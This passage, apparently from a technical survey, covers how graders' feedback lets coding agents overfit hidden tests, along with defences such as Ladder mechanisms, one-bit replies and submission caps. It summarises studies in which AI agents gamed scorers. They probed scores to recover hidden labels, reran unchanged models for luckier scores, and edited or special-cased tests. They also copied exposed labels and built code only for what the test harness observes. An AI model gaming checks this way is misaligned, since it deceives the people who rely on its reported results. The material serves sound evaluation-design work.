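His remedy, the Shaky Ladder, adds random noise both to the comparison with the previous best and to the reported score. Its error shrinks as *n*^(−0.4), apart from logarithmic factors. The exponent again comes from balancing two errors. If the noise has size *σ*, the step must be at least about that large, which allows at most about 1/*σ* reports. Differential privacy, which Thresholdout also relies on, limits the overfitting from these reports to about 1/(*nσ*^1.5). The noise and the overfitting are equal when *σ* = *n*^(−0.4). Halving the error now takes 5.7 times as many tests, instead of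 eight.

Stopping the attack in simulations took less noise than the theorem suggests. Noise about three times as large as the chance variation in a random list's score removed most of the attacker's advantage. For 10,000 tests, that is a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, which many designers could accept. For the date parser's 200 tests, it would be almost 11 points, which would make the replies close to useless.

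Hardt argued that a better rate would be hard to reach, because any improvement would also improve the best known method for answering adaptive queries in general. In November 2026, Gribelyuk and colleagues published a mechanism that makes that improvement. Applied to a leaderboard, it should give an error of order 1/√*n* for up to about *n* submissions, ignoring logarithmic factors. The Shaky Ladder would again have the lower error only from around *n*^1.2 submissions, which is about 63,000 for 10,000 tests. These comparisons leave out constants, so they don't show which rule would work better in practice.

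### One bit per submission

Bertran and colleagues remove the score altogether. Their grader reports only whether a submission beats the best so far, and an improvement of any size counts. The run ends after 50 submissions or seven improvements.

The bound follows from where the improvements can fall. Everything the agent has learned by the time it writes its *j*-th improvement is contained in the positions of the improvements up to that point. The first submission always counts as one, which leaves *j* − 1 to spread over the other 49 submissions, so the number of possible histories is at most

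*N*_*j* = C(49, *j* − 1),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Each history leads to one fixed program, to which Hoeffding's inequality applies. If the bounds for the seven improvements share a 5% chance of failure equally, the *j*-th one has an error of at most

√( ln(2*N*_*j* × 7/0.05) / (2*n*) ).

The table gives the result for the 5,000 validation examples in some of their tasks, and for a grader with 200 tests.

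| Improvement | Possible histories | Error with 5,000 tests | Error with 200 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.4 points | 11.9 points |
| 2 | 49 | 3.1 | 15.4 |
| 3 | 1,176 | 3.6 | 17.8 |
| 4 | 18,424 | 3.9 | 19.7 |
| 5 | 211,876 | 4.2 | 21.2 |
| 6 | 1,906,884 | 4.5 | 22.4 |
| 7 | 13,983,816 | 4.7 | 23.5 |

The error only doubles as the number of histories rises from 1 to 14 million, because it depends on the logarithm of that number. All seven bounds hold simultaneously with 95% confidence. If the interval around a late improvement lies entirely above the interval around an early one, the agent has made real progress.

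Bertran and colleagues' version of the bound for observed scores is tighter still. For an image classifier with about 94% accuracy on 5,000 examples, the interval shrinks from 4.7 points on either side to 2.5 below and 2.0 above. Across their five classification tasks, validation and holdout accuracy differed by at most 1.9 points, always within the bounds.

To test whether such sparse replies hamper an agent, Bertran and colleagues ran Claude Opus agents on the eight machine-learning tasks mentioned in the previous section. The agents received either an exact validation score or the single bit, with three runs per condition on each task. On the separate holdout, agents given the single bit did as well as those given exact scores, or slightly better, on all eight tasks. The researchers suggest that the agents were mostly choosing between strategies that differed greatly in quality, so knowing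 which was better was enough.

The result shows that one-bit replies did little harm to these agents' performance, though three runs are too few to detect a small loss. It can't show that the replies prevented overfitting, because agents that received full scores as feedback hadn't visibly overfitted either.

The result is also hard to carry over to ordinary programming because the agents had at least 20,000 training examples for most tasks and could set some aside to measure their own progress. An agent that writes a date parser from a description and five public tests can't do this. If the only feedback it gets is "not improved", it doesn't know whether it misread the output format or fell one date short of improving.

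The one-bit rule sets no minimum improvement, so an agent can still inflate its score by selecting many small changes. The section on repeated queries described an agent that tries 19 optional parser rules, none of which affects accuracy on dates in general, and keeps each one that raises its score. The agent only needs to know whether each change raised the score, so it would still add about 7 points to the measured score with one-bit replies. On average, about six of the 19 changes count as improvements, so a cap of seven improvements would leave most of the gain in place.

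The Ladder with a 5-point step would block this procedure, because each rule can move the score by at most 2 points, too little to trigger a new report. But the step would also hide a real gain of 2 points. A designer could combine the two ideas by replying "improved" only when a submission wins by a set margin. The count of histories would still hold, and the agent would have fewer chances to act on luck.

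Dwork and colleagues had proposed SparseValidate, a more general version of the one-bit reply, in 2015. The analyst may ask any yes-or-no question about the holdout, with a budget of *m* questions and a smaller budget of *B* "yes" answers. This allows at most about *m*^*B* transcripts, and the proof needs no added noise. A designer could use SparseValidate to warn an agent that its hidden score is more than 10 points below its public one. The guarantee is strongest when "yes" is rare and signals a problem, because ordinary submissions then use up none of the budget for "yes" answers.

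### Several scores and many notions of "best"

The Ladder and the one-bit rule rely on most submissions not setting a record, which is the case when there is a single score. Allouah and Duchi examine what happens when a grader reports several scores and users can weight them as they like.

Suppose the date parser's grader gives one score for slash dates and another for written dates. Three submissions get these results:

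| Submission | Slash dates | Written dates | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| 2 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 10% | 90% | 50% |

A leaderboard based on the average score records one improvement, when submission 2 overtakes submission 1. But someone who cares only about written dates would rank submission 3 first by 30 points. A grader that reports the best result under every weighting must therefore give some feedback on all three.

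Allouah and Duchi define frontier capacity as the length of the longest sequence of submissions in which each one beats all earlier ones by a set margin under at least one weighting of the criteria. This capacity grows exponentially with the number of criteria, so a modest number can be enough for each of *k* submissions to set a record under some weighting.

Their proof turns this into an attack. The attacker prepares a sequence of score profiles, each certain to be the best so far under a known weighting, and adds to each one a small change that depends on a question about the hidden data. The new submission is still the best so far under that weighting, so the grader has to report its score, and the attacker subtracts the known part to get the answer. The attacker can therefore get answers to as many adaptive questions as there are profiles.

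This is why the number of tests needed grows as √*k* instead of log *k* once the number of criteria reaches some multiple of log *k*. If *k* goes from 100 to 10,000, log *k* doubles and √*k* rises tenfold. The leaderboard then needs as many tests as answering every adaptive question would. Below that point, the number of tests needed grows exponentially with the number of criteria.

Allouah and Duchi prove that the √*k* penalty remains even if the grader hides the numbers and names only the winning submission under each weighting. The attacker can submit two programs with the same profile, one that carries the unknown answer and one that carries a known threshold. The winner's name shows whether the answer is above or below the threshold, and repeating this with new thresholds narrows the range in which the answer can lie.

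They also give a defence, the Frontier Ladder, which keeps a list of noisy score profiles and adds a new one only if it beats the list by a margin under some weighting. Its dependence on frontier capacity is close to the best possible, but it still needs a large test set when that capacity is large.

**Attacks on real benchmarks.** The previous section gave the average results of Allouah and Duchi's router attacks on four language-model benchmarks. The table breaks them down by benchmark, with 250 trials for each. A false winner is a final router that ranks first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones. "Average only" means that the grader revealed only record-setting averages. "Task scores" means that it revealed all the scores of any router that no earlier router had beaten on every task.

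| Benchmark | Criteria | False winners, average only | False winners, task scores | Routers that got a reply, average only | Routers that got a reply, task scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 56.0% | 93.2% | 2.2 | 1,018 |
| LiveBench | 6 | 76.0% | 88.4% | 2.3 | 529 |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 0.8% | 99.2% | 0.008 | 12,964 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 61.2% | 100% | 1.8 | 1,787 |
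| Mean | | 48.5% | 95.2% | | |

The last two columns show how this happens. When the grader reported an average only if it set a record, about two random routers per trial got an informative reply, and almost none did on HELM Lite. Hundreds or thousands got one when the grader reported task scores. No final router ranked first on fresh questions in any trial.

The 48.5% is high for a grader that replied only about twice, which is too few replies for the final router to have combined many lucky guesses. It more likely mostly copied the luckiest of up to 32,768 random routers, which can happen with that many submissions even if the grader reports only records. Neither condition included a minimum step. When Allouah and Duchi added a margin of half a point on HELM Capabilities, false winners fell to 8.4% with the average alone and to 66.8% with task scores. Larger margins reduced them further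 but began to hide real improvements.

Coding agents seldom submit 32,768 random programs. The strongest evidence from these attacks is about what a grader reveals, because both conditions used the same routers and questions.

**Category scores.** A designer can tell an agent where its parser is weak and still limit the damage by having the grader compare submissions on one criterion at a time. The frontier capacity then grows only in proportion to the number of criteria, rather than steeply as it does when every mixture of criteria is allowed. The date parser's grader could run a separate Ladder for slash dates, two-digit years and misspelt months. With a step of 5 points, the three Ladders would make at most 63 reports in total, compared with 21 for a single Ladder. Each category contains fewer tests than the whole set, however, so its scores are noisier and may need a larger step.

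Another option is to use the overall score to determine when the grader replies, and to include the category scores only in those replies. In Bertran and colleagues' setting, with 5,000 tests and seven improvements, three category scores rounded to 5 points would add about 13 bits to each "improved" reply. The error bound at the seventh improvement would rise from 4.7 to 8.8 points, an increase the designer can calculate in advance.

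**Results for every test.** Reporting the result of each test reveals much more, because it makes each of the 200 hidden tests a separate criterion. The theorem doesn't cover this case directly, since it treats each criterion as an average over many examples, but the same weakness is plainer here. Any version of the parser that passes a test no earlier version passed has set a record on that test, and the agent can see which change was responsible. A Ladder on the overall score offers no protection if the grader also prints these results. A designer who wants to give agents results for each test can take them from a separate set of tests that doesn't count towards the grade.

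## Limits on the number of submissions

Designers of agent evaluations can use a submission limit to control how many replies the agent gets, in addition to using a scoring rule to control what each reply reveals. They can borrow most forms of limit from programming contests and university courses.

The simplest limit is a cap on total submissions. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) allows 50 per problem. In 2026 it also required a one-minute delay between submissions, as Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) report in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*. The delay slows a burst of guesses but doesn't lower the total, since a contestant with three problems in a five-hour session could still make all 150 submissions in half the time.

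A daily cap limits the total number of submissions only if there is also a deadline. The Kaggle contest that Whitehill attacked allowed five submissions a day, which would be 300 over two months. Autograder.io, a grading server for programming courses, also uses daily limits, and instructors can give a student group extra submissions, according to EECS Autograder's *"Bonus Submission" and "Late Day" Tokens*.

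Marmoset, another course grader, lets a student whose program passes all the public tests spend a token to run the hidden ones, which it calls release tests. *The Marmoset Project*, from the University of Maryland, describes giving each student two or three tokens, each of which returns 24 hours after use. The reply gives the number of tests passed and the names of the first two that failed. In the Maryland example, a poker program passes seven of 12 release tests, and the first two failures are "full_house" and "4_of_a_kind". If the 12 tests always run in the same order, there are 299 possible replies, or 8.2 bits, compared with 12 bits for a full list of results. The names also tell the student which poker hands to check.

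At the University of Waterloo, students normally start with three tokens and regain one every 12 hours. Someone who starts a week before the deadline can run about 17 release tests, while someone who starts on the last evening gets three. This rewards an early start, which matters less for an agent because it can wait for more tokens. A designer who wants to limit what the agent learns therefore needs to cap the total number of tests as well as the refill rate.

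A score penalty discourages extra submissions without capping their number. In the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), each wrong submission before an accepted one adds 20 minutes to a team's penalty time. Penalty time only breaks ties between teams that solved the same number of problems, and wrong submissions to a problem the team never solves add nothing. An agent judged only on the number of problems solved could therefore ignore the penalty. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that a language model solved 10 of the 12 problems from the 2025 World Finals with up to 1,000 submissions per problem, and solved eight of those within 100 submissions. Under the ICPC rule, solving a problem on the hundredth submission would add 1,980 minutes for wrong submissions, more than six times the length of the 300-minute contest.

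The strictest limit is a single submission, the default in Inspect, which gives the agent no feedback from the grader before its grade. A looser limit allows one final submission after the last reply, but gives no feedback on it. For example, Waterloo students who have run out of tokens can still hand in a new version, but they don't see the results. They can use what they learned from the last reply without learning anything more about the tests.

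### What counts as a submission

A cap of 20 submissions limits what an agent learns from the grader only if the designer counts every reply that could influence later work, no matter who received it.

Suppose nine agents work on the date parser. Each has 20 submissions, and each reply says only whether the score beat that agent's best so far. If the agents never communicate and an evaluator picks the best result, they can reach nine times as many programs as one agent. The limit on the failure rate of a program that passes all 200 tests then rises from 8.1% to 9.2%. If the agents share their replies, the last submission can depend on 179 earlier ones, and the same formula gives a limit of 64%. Agents that share replies should therefore have a single cap on their combined submissions.

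An agent that restarts with an empty memory and no old files is like a separate agent that never communicates with the first. If its notes survive, or if a person rewrites its instructions after reading the earlier scores, the grader's earlier replies still count.

Failed runs are harder to classify. In its tests on SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) gave each model five tries to produce a patch and reran those that ended in a system failure, such as a container that hung. That is fair when the machine is at fault. But an agent could also probe the hidden tests by deliberately making its program hang instead of crash. If the grader then reports a system failure and doesn't count the submission, the agent has learned about the tests without using up a try. A grader can prevent this by retrying without telling the agent, and by counting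 the submission if it sends any reply after the hidden tests have started.

A grader can run a preliminary check and not count submissions that fail it towards the limit. EECS Autograder's *Rejecting Submissions that Fail Required Checks* describes this arrangement for a daily limit. Rejected submissions reveal nothing about the hidden tests as long as the check uses no hidden test material.

When Deng and colleagues ran a model on the IOI 2026 problems, they counted only programs that the judge evaluated. Drafts did not count, and neither did reviews by Arbiter, their bug-finding model, because Arbiter never saw the official tests. Two of the six problems needed several separate programs, which had to share the 50 submissions for that problem. These rules correctly count what the system learned from the judge, but they leave out the large amount of computation behind each submission.

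### How a cap changes a contest score

Language-model results at the olympiad show how much a score depends on the submission cap and on how a system uses the submissions it allows. The table combines results from OpenAI's paper, Ficek and colleagues, Deng and colleagues, and Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*. The maximum score is 600.

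| Contest and gold threshold | Model | Submissions per problem | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI 2024, about 360 | o1-ioi | 50, picked at random | 156 |
| | o1-ioi | 50, selected by the system | 213 |
| | o1-ioi | 10,000 | 362.14 |
| | o3 | 50, selected from 1,024 | 395.64 |
| IOI 2025, 438.3 | gpt-oss-120b | 50, picked at random | 300.10 |
| | gpt-oss-120b | 50, selected by the system | 446.75 |
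| | Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC | 10 | 343.9 |
| | Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC | 50, with feedback after every 10 | 502.0 |
| IOI 2026, 361.12 | gpt-oss-120b | 50, with feedback from the judge | 334.6 |
| | gpt-oss-120b | 50, with reviews by Arbiter | 385.46 |

Raising the cap from 50 to 10,000 added 149 points to o1-ioi's score and lifted it just over the gold threshold. Overfitting probably explains little of this. The model sampled its programs from the problem statement, without using the judge's replies, so trying more of them adds only logarithmically to the error. For 10,000 programs fixed in advance and 200 randomly drawn tests, a program that passes everything has a failure rate below about 6%, with 95% confidence. (Olympiad tests aren't random draws, so this is only a rough guide.)

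Both scores depend on whether the system can generate a good program, but the score with 50 submissions also depends on how well it chooses which programs to submit. OpenAI's selection method grouped programs that gave the same outputs on test inputs written by the model, then ranked the groups. It recovered 57 of the 206 points that separated random selection from the score with 10,000 submissions.

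Later systems got much better at choosing which programs to submit. Samadi and colleagues ran a tournament in which a model compared programs in pairs, and scored 147 points more than with random choice. Their score under the same cap also rose with the number of drafts, from 332.27 with 50 per subtask to 446.75 with 5,000. A cap on submissions therefore doesn't make two systems comparable if one can generate 100 times as many drafts.

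Ficek and colleagues' system submitted ten programs per problem to the judge, read the score on each subtask, and wrote the next batch with three earlier programs as references. Four more rounds added 158 points to the larger model's score. Its 50 submissions with feedback did about as well as 200 programs it wrote without feedback, which scored 505 when the researchers counted the best result on each subtask. But the system chose those 50 from up to 1,000 drafts, and better selection could account for part of the gain.

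On the ICPC problems, where the judge returns only pass or fail, the same procedure raised the number solved from 9.0 to 9.6 and then produced no further gains. Ficek and colleagues suggest that pass/fail replies help less than subtask scores. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the type of reply, because the model had only three unsolved problems left and couldn't earn partial credit.

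During the 2026 olympiad, a version of their system scored 535.4 under the contestants' time and submission limits. The best human scored 498.27.

An agent that can check its own work has less need of the judge. In Deng and colleagues' IOI experiment, the model scored higher when it revised its programs with Arbiter's reviews than when it spent its submissions on feedback from the judge. They also compared budgets of one and eight submissions on hard problems from the USA Computing Olympiad, again with gpt-oss-120b:

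| Source of feedback | One submission | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Official judge | 20.5 | 35.5 |
| Arbiter's verdict and diagnosis | 32.8 | 39.1 |

Cutting the number of allowed submissions from eight to one lowered performance by 15 points with the judge's feedback and by about six with Arbiter's. The researchers didn't match the amount of computation, and the single-submission comparison allowed one revision with the judge but up to eight with Arbiter, so some of the difference comes from extra work rather than better feedback.

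### Nine agents and an unlimited scorer

The olympiad systems showed no sign of trying to exploit the hidden tests. A study at Anthropic, in which agents did try to exploit the scorer, shows the kinds of attempts that a cap on submissions has to withstand.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 an open research problem. A small, weak language model labels some training data, often wrongly, and the agents must use those labels to train a stronger model. The measure is the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

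PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best achievable score − teacher's score),

where the best achievable score is what the strong model gets when it trains on correct labels. With a teacher at 60% and a ceiling of 80%, a student at 75% would have a PGR of 0.75.

Each of the nine agents had its own sandbox, but they shared a forum and a store of code. The researchers removed the test labels from the sandboxes. An agent could submit predictions to a remote server any number of times, and the server returned a score, the PGR, each time. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a dataset of chat preferences. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

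Some of the agents' methods exploited the scorer. One agent trained the same method with many random seeds, kept the model with the best test score, used it to train the next generation, and repeated this. Agents also recovered hidden labels by trying different answers on the five test examples they were least sure of and comparing the scores, which works because an exact score changes when one answer does.

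Agents also found shortcuts in the data they already had, and limiting the scorer's replies would not have prevented these. On a mathematics dataset, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right. On a coding dataset, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge.

Wen and colleagues report that submission caps suppressed the hacks only when extremely tight, at around 10 submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical cap, the agents budgeted their submissions and the same hacks appeared. The researchers observed this while running the system and give no hacking rates for different caps.

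Simple arithmetic suggests that even a small submission budget leaves room to exploit the scores. Recovering five yes-or-no labels one at a time takes five submissions after an initial one. Those five are half of a budget of 10, but only 2.5% of a budget of 200. A small budget also leaves room for seed selection. If scores vary randomly between seeds, the best of 100 will lie about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 10 about 1.5. Cutting the number of tries by 90% therefore removes only about 40% of the gain from luck.

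Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says the researchers detected and disqualified the gamed entries it describes, so the hacks don't by themselves discredit the 0.97. The best method also worked on two datasets the agents hadn't used to develop it, with a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on coding. Wen and colleagues allowed some tuning of numerical settings on the new datasets, so these checks weren't completely blind. When they tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise.

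They recommend testing the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets. More data of a similar kind may not be enough. For mathematics and coding, they had built a second test set from harder or different problems, and methods that exploited patterns in the data did well on it too.

### Resubmitting the same work for a luckier score

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) described a follow-up with a better-protected scorer. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents looked for training methods that would reduce one kind of bad behaviour, such as deception or giving in to a user's mistaken belief, in a small language model. The agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of predictions, so they could no longer change one answer and watch the score. The scorer returned an overall score, a score for each of the three to five benchmarks,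 and a pass or fail on general ability. A separate model read the code of every method before it ran.

The study limited each method to about 30 minutes of training on one GPU and each team to 48 hours. Every new attempt began in a fresh session, but the agent kept a file of its past attempts and their scores across sessions.

Across ten kinds of bad behaviour, the agents proposed 1,601 methods. A monitor that read their reasoning flagged 39 as cheating, and 26 of those were re-runs of an unchanged model in the hope of a higher score. One agent called this "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and the researchers reported none of them. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because the model still tends to reveal such intentions in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

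Resubmitting the same work teaches an agent nothing about how to improve its model, but it can raise the agent's best score because the scorer is noisy. Some of the benchmarks use a language model to grade answers, and the same work can get a different grade the second time. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, an agent that submits one model 10 times can expect its best score to be about 3 points too high. With 20 submissions, the expected error is nearly 4 points.

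A grader can close this loophole by storing one score per submission and returning the stored score whenever the same work comes back. Such a repeat needn't count towards the cap, because the agent learns nothing new from it. Deciding which submissions count as the same is harder. If the grader compares files, an agent can add a comment and have the work scored again. It is safer to compare behaviour and give the same score to any two programs whose outputs match on every hidden test. When the program or the grader makes random choices, the designer can also make those choices the same for every submission.

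None of this matters for the date parser as long as the function and the tests are deterministic, because a second run gives the same count. But many test suites contain a test that passes or fails depending on timing or network conditions. Course graders have this problem too. EECS Autograder's *How-tos and FAQ* warns instructors that rerunning a submission can change a student's score and advises them to save all grades first.

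Storing scores doesn't correct for luck among different submissions. Chen and colleagues point out that their best score for each problem is biased upwards because it is the highest of about 150 noisy scores. Scoring the top few submissions again with new random choices would remove the part of this bias due to a noisy grader, but removing the part due to which tests the grader holds would require new tests. Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark hidden throughout, and on it the top method beat the untrained model for all ten kinds of behaviour.

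### Fewer replies or smaller ones

A designer can limit what an agent learns by sending fewer replies or by putting less information in each. With *k* replies of at most *b* bits, there are at most 2^(*kb*) transcripts, so the transcript bound depends on the replies only through *kb*. Halving the number of replies therefore gives the same guarantee as halving their maximum size. Doubling the number of hidden tests tightens the bound at least as much as either change.

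Suppose the designer of the date-parser task wants 95% confidence that a program passing all 200 tests has a true failure rate below 10%. The earlier formula for perfect scores gives a budget of 24.5 bits.

| Reply | Maximum bits | Replies within the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the score beat the best so far | 1 | 24 |
| Score rounded to the nearest 5 points | 4.39 | 5 |
| Number of inputs passed | 7.65 | 3 |
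| Pass or fail for each input | 200 | 0 |

If a run ends at the first pass, pass/fail replies don't multiply the number of possible transcripts, as in the earlier example with 20 submissions, so the same guarantee would allow about 24 million submissions. A strict cap on submissions to such a grader mostly limits the agent's chance to repair its work and does little to improve the measurement, unless the agent can make "pass" easier to reach by other means. ImpossibleBench, covered in the next section, examines how repeated submissions affect cheating.

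The bit budget accounts only for the size of a reply, but the Anthropic agents show that its form matters too. Rounding the PGR so that one changed answer seldom moved it would have hindered the label recovery, which was possible under every practical cap on submissions. Seed selection only requires comparing two scores, so it would still work with rounded scores or even one-bit replies. A minimum step between reported scores, as in the Ladder, would hide most of the small gains that seed selection gets by luck.

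Limiting submissions does little to stop error output from revealing the tests, so a designer also has to control that output. The University of Waterloo's guide for Marmoset instructors describes one setting for when students may run release tests and another for how much of the error output they see. For the second, the university recommends showing the complete stack trace or printed output and controlling the feedback inside the test scripts. This gives a careful instructor precise control over what students read, but with a coding agent, any script that prints an input by mistake reveals that test.

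Smaller replies hurt an agent most when it has few other ways to check its work, which was not the case for the agents that Bertran and colleagues tested. An agent with five public tests may get more from three exact counts than from 24 yes-or-no answers, even though the two are about equal in the table. It could use the first count to find out whether it has misread the task, and the other two to check its largest changes.

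## Experiments that vary what coding agents see of their tests

An agent can learn about its tests by reading the test files, running the tests, or getting replies from the grader. Since October 2025, several research groups have allowed or blocked these sources of information and counted how often agents did the requested work and how often they only satisfied the tests. Most of the cheating the groups recorded depended on files that the agents could open. Agents without feedback handed in faulty work that a short reply would have helped them repair.

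### Reading and editing the tests

When an agent passes an ordinary task, researchers can't easily tell whether it solved the task or took a shortcut. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removes this ambiguity by making the tests contradict the task description. It takes tasks from existing benchmarks and uses a language model to change the tests in one of two ways. A one-off change replaces a single expected value, for example by requiring `f(2) == 5` instead of `f(2) == 4`. A conflicting change keeps the correct line and adds the wrong one, so no ordinary function can pass both. The instructions give the description priority over the tests, so any agent that passes has cheated.

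The main set contains 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified in each version. The researchers ran every changed test on the correct repair and on the untouched code, and kept the test only if both failed it. Agents could read and edit the test files, although the instructions forbade editing. They could submit up to ten times and received feedback on failed tests. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. On 103 algorithmic problems from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench, it passed only 2.9% of the one-off versions.

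Agents cheated by editing the tests, adding a special case for the tested input, counting calls so that the same input could produce a different output the second time, or returning an object that compares equal to anything. Editing the tests accounted for more than 79% of the cheats by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder on conflicting tasks, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods regularly.

Zhong and colleagues then compared full access to the tests, read-only access and no access. With read-only access, agents did about as well on the original tasks as with full access. They could no longer pass by editing the tests, but they could still pass by writing code that special-cased them. Hiding the tests cut passes on the impossible tasks to near zero, but it also lowered success on the original tasks, where agents usually pass honestly.

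The near-zero rate is good evidence that hiding tests blocks this kind of cheating. It shows little about how willing the agents were to cheat, because the benchmark counts only successful cheats. An agent that can't see the line `f(2) == 5` can't know that it should return 5. The researchers think most of the remaining passes came from agents that had made their code more general to handle unexpected tests.

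Visible answers cause similar trouble in machine-learning work. In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) adapted 34 Kaggle tasks, each with training data, a public evaluation file with the labels included, and a private evaluation set. After every round, the model received an automated user message with its public score and an instruction to improve it, for up to 30 rounds. Thirteen models attempted each task three times, for a total of 1,326 runs.

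A language model read the code from each round and flagged code that used the public labels as a shortcut. It flagged 403 runs (30%), across all 34 tasks and 12 of the 13 models, though the paper's conclusion gives the number as 462. On a sample of rounds, it agreed with the majority of human reviewers 92% of the time. Its errors were more often missed shortcuts than false flags, so the true number may be higher.

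The agent copied the labels into its predictions in 53% of the flagged rounds and trained on them in 47%, and in some rounds it did both. On a task that required locating characters in images, Claude Opus 4.6 copied the labels and scored 1.00 on the public set and 0.00 on the private set.

The agents could copy the labels only because the labels were in the workspace. A grader on a separate server could have reported the same public scores without exposing them. Bertran and colleagues' agents also received exact scores, but on validation data they couldn't open, and they didn't visibly overfit. The comparison is imperfect because nobody was pressing those agents for a higher score, but it suggests that exposing the labels did more harm than reporting exact scores.

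An experimenter can also expose such files by accident. Cuadron and Gupta tested how agents respond to a supervisor that sometimes rejects correct work. In their first run, the software stored the schedule of these false alarms in a directory the agent could read. GPT-5.6 opened at least one of the files in 13% to 19% of attempts. It resubmitted its work unchanged after 11.3% of the false alarms, compared with 1.4% after the researchers moved the files out of reach, although the supervisor's message was the same both times.

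### Running a suite without reading it

An agent that can run the tests but not read them can't copy their expected values, but it can still tailor its work to what they check. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, studied this with GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, running either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. The agents had to rebuild a data table with sorting, row selection and resizable columns, originally written for the web framework React, as a reusable library for another framework, Angular.

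The suite has 222 tests that operate the table in a browser. The tests need an application that uses the library, so the agent also writes a small demo application for them to run on. The agent sees only each test's name and whether it passed.

Each model made three attempts under each of three conditions. In the first, the agent had no access to the test suite. In the second, it could run the suite without limit and was told to use it "as a development aid, not as the goal". The third gave the same access but dropped that instruction and changed some others.

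The researchers also inspected four parts of each library: selection, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation. They counted a part as dead if the library contained working code for it but the demo used its own copy, and as missing if the library had no such code.

| Condition | Claude Opus 4.7, tests passed | GPT-5.5, tests passed | Runs with a dead or missing part |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suite | 177, 165, 189 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 6 |
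| Suite, with the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 221, 222, 161 | 2 of 6 |
| Suite, without the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 222, 221, 221 | 5 of 6 |

Of the 12 runs with access to the suite, one never used it and scored 161. The other 11 scored at least 221, but seven of them had dead or missing library parts. One GPT-5.5 agent delivered a single 1,758-line file and no library. Another wrote that it would "implement only the behavior the harness can observe".

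Ma and colleagues confirmed that all 12 dead parts were unused by replacing each part's code with code that does nothing. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed, because the demo had its own resizing code. The same change broke 12 of the 29 tests in a Claude run whose demo did use the library.

This failure differs from the overfitting described in earlier sections because the demos did sort and resize, and would probably pass new tests of the same behaviour. The code was also required to be reusable by other programs, but no test checked this and the agents neglected it.

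Less detailed replies might not have prevented this. The test names told the agents which behaviours counted, but an agent that saw only the number of passed tests could also have reached 222 with a self-contained demo. Ma and colleagues didn't vary the reply, but they suggest trying replies that give only counts, limiting the number of runs, or giving a single verdict at the end.

A more direct remedy is for the grader to supply its own demo, so that only code in the library can pass. The researchers did this to score the six runs without the suite, whose agents had written no demo. They had to adapt the demo by hand for each run because every agent had designed its library differently. If the task specified the library's interface in advance, a grader could do this automatically.

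Withholding the suite also had a drawback. Each of the six runs without it ended with between 33 and 74 behaviours wrong, although the agent considered the work finished. The agents wrote their own unit tests, but none tried the library in a browser as a user would.

The study covers one task, with three runs per model and condition. The agents with the suite also worked longer. Claude's runs took 65 to 221 minutes with it and 17 to 27 minutes without it. Part of the higher score may come from this extra effort, although the agents probably kept working because the suite showed that they weren't finished.

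### Instructions, pressure and a way to stop

Instructions change how often agents cheat, but the effect varies greatly with the task and the model. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose instruction and 1% of the time when told to stop and explain any flawed test. The same change lowered o3's rate from over 85% to 33%. On the SWE-bench tasks, strict wording lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's only from 55% to 50%.

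Chen and colleagues tested three wordings of the instructions with four models on three tasks, for 12 runs per wording. Under the default instructions, the models exploited the public labels in all 12 runs. They did so in nine runs when reminded that the labels belonged to a held-out test split, and in one when explicitly banned from using the labels for training, tuning or prediction.

They also varied the tone of the user's messages. With mild requests such as "Please try another clean improvement", three of the 12 runs used a shortcut by the fifth round, and the average first shortcut came around round 20. With insistent messages such as "This still is not enough!!!", nine runs used a shortcut by the fifth round, and the average first shortcut came around round 4. With hostile messages that included swearing, five runs did so by the fifth round. Each setting had only 12 runs, so the drop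 from nine to five could easily be chance, but the difference between mild and insistent messages is larger.

A ban works only as far as the model obeys it, and GPT-5.5 tailored its code to the tests in both runs where it had the warning and used the suite. A ban also doesn't reduce what the agent can learn about the tests, so a designer can't use it to tighten the bounds on overfitting.

Agents may sometimes have cheated because they had no other way to finish. In Zhong and colleagues' standard setup, the agent kept working for a fixed number of turns and received a message after each failed submission that tests were still failing. When the researchers let agents end the run by flagging the task for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate on conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Success on the original tasks dropped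 slightly.

This option is easy to add to any grader, reveals nothing about the tests, and gives the designer a list of tasks whose tests may be wrong. However, these models all date from 2025, and newer ones may respond differently.

### What feedback is worth to a working agent

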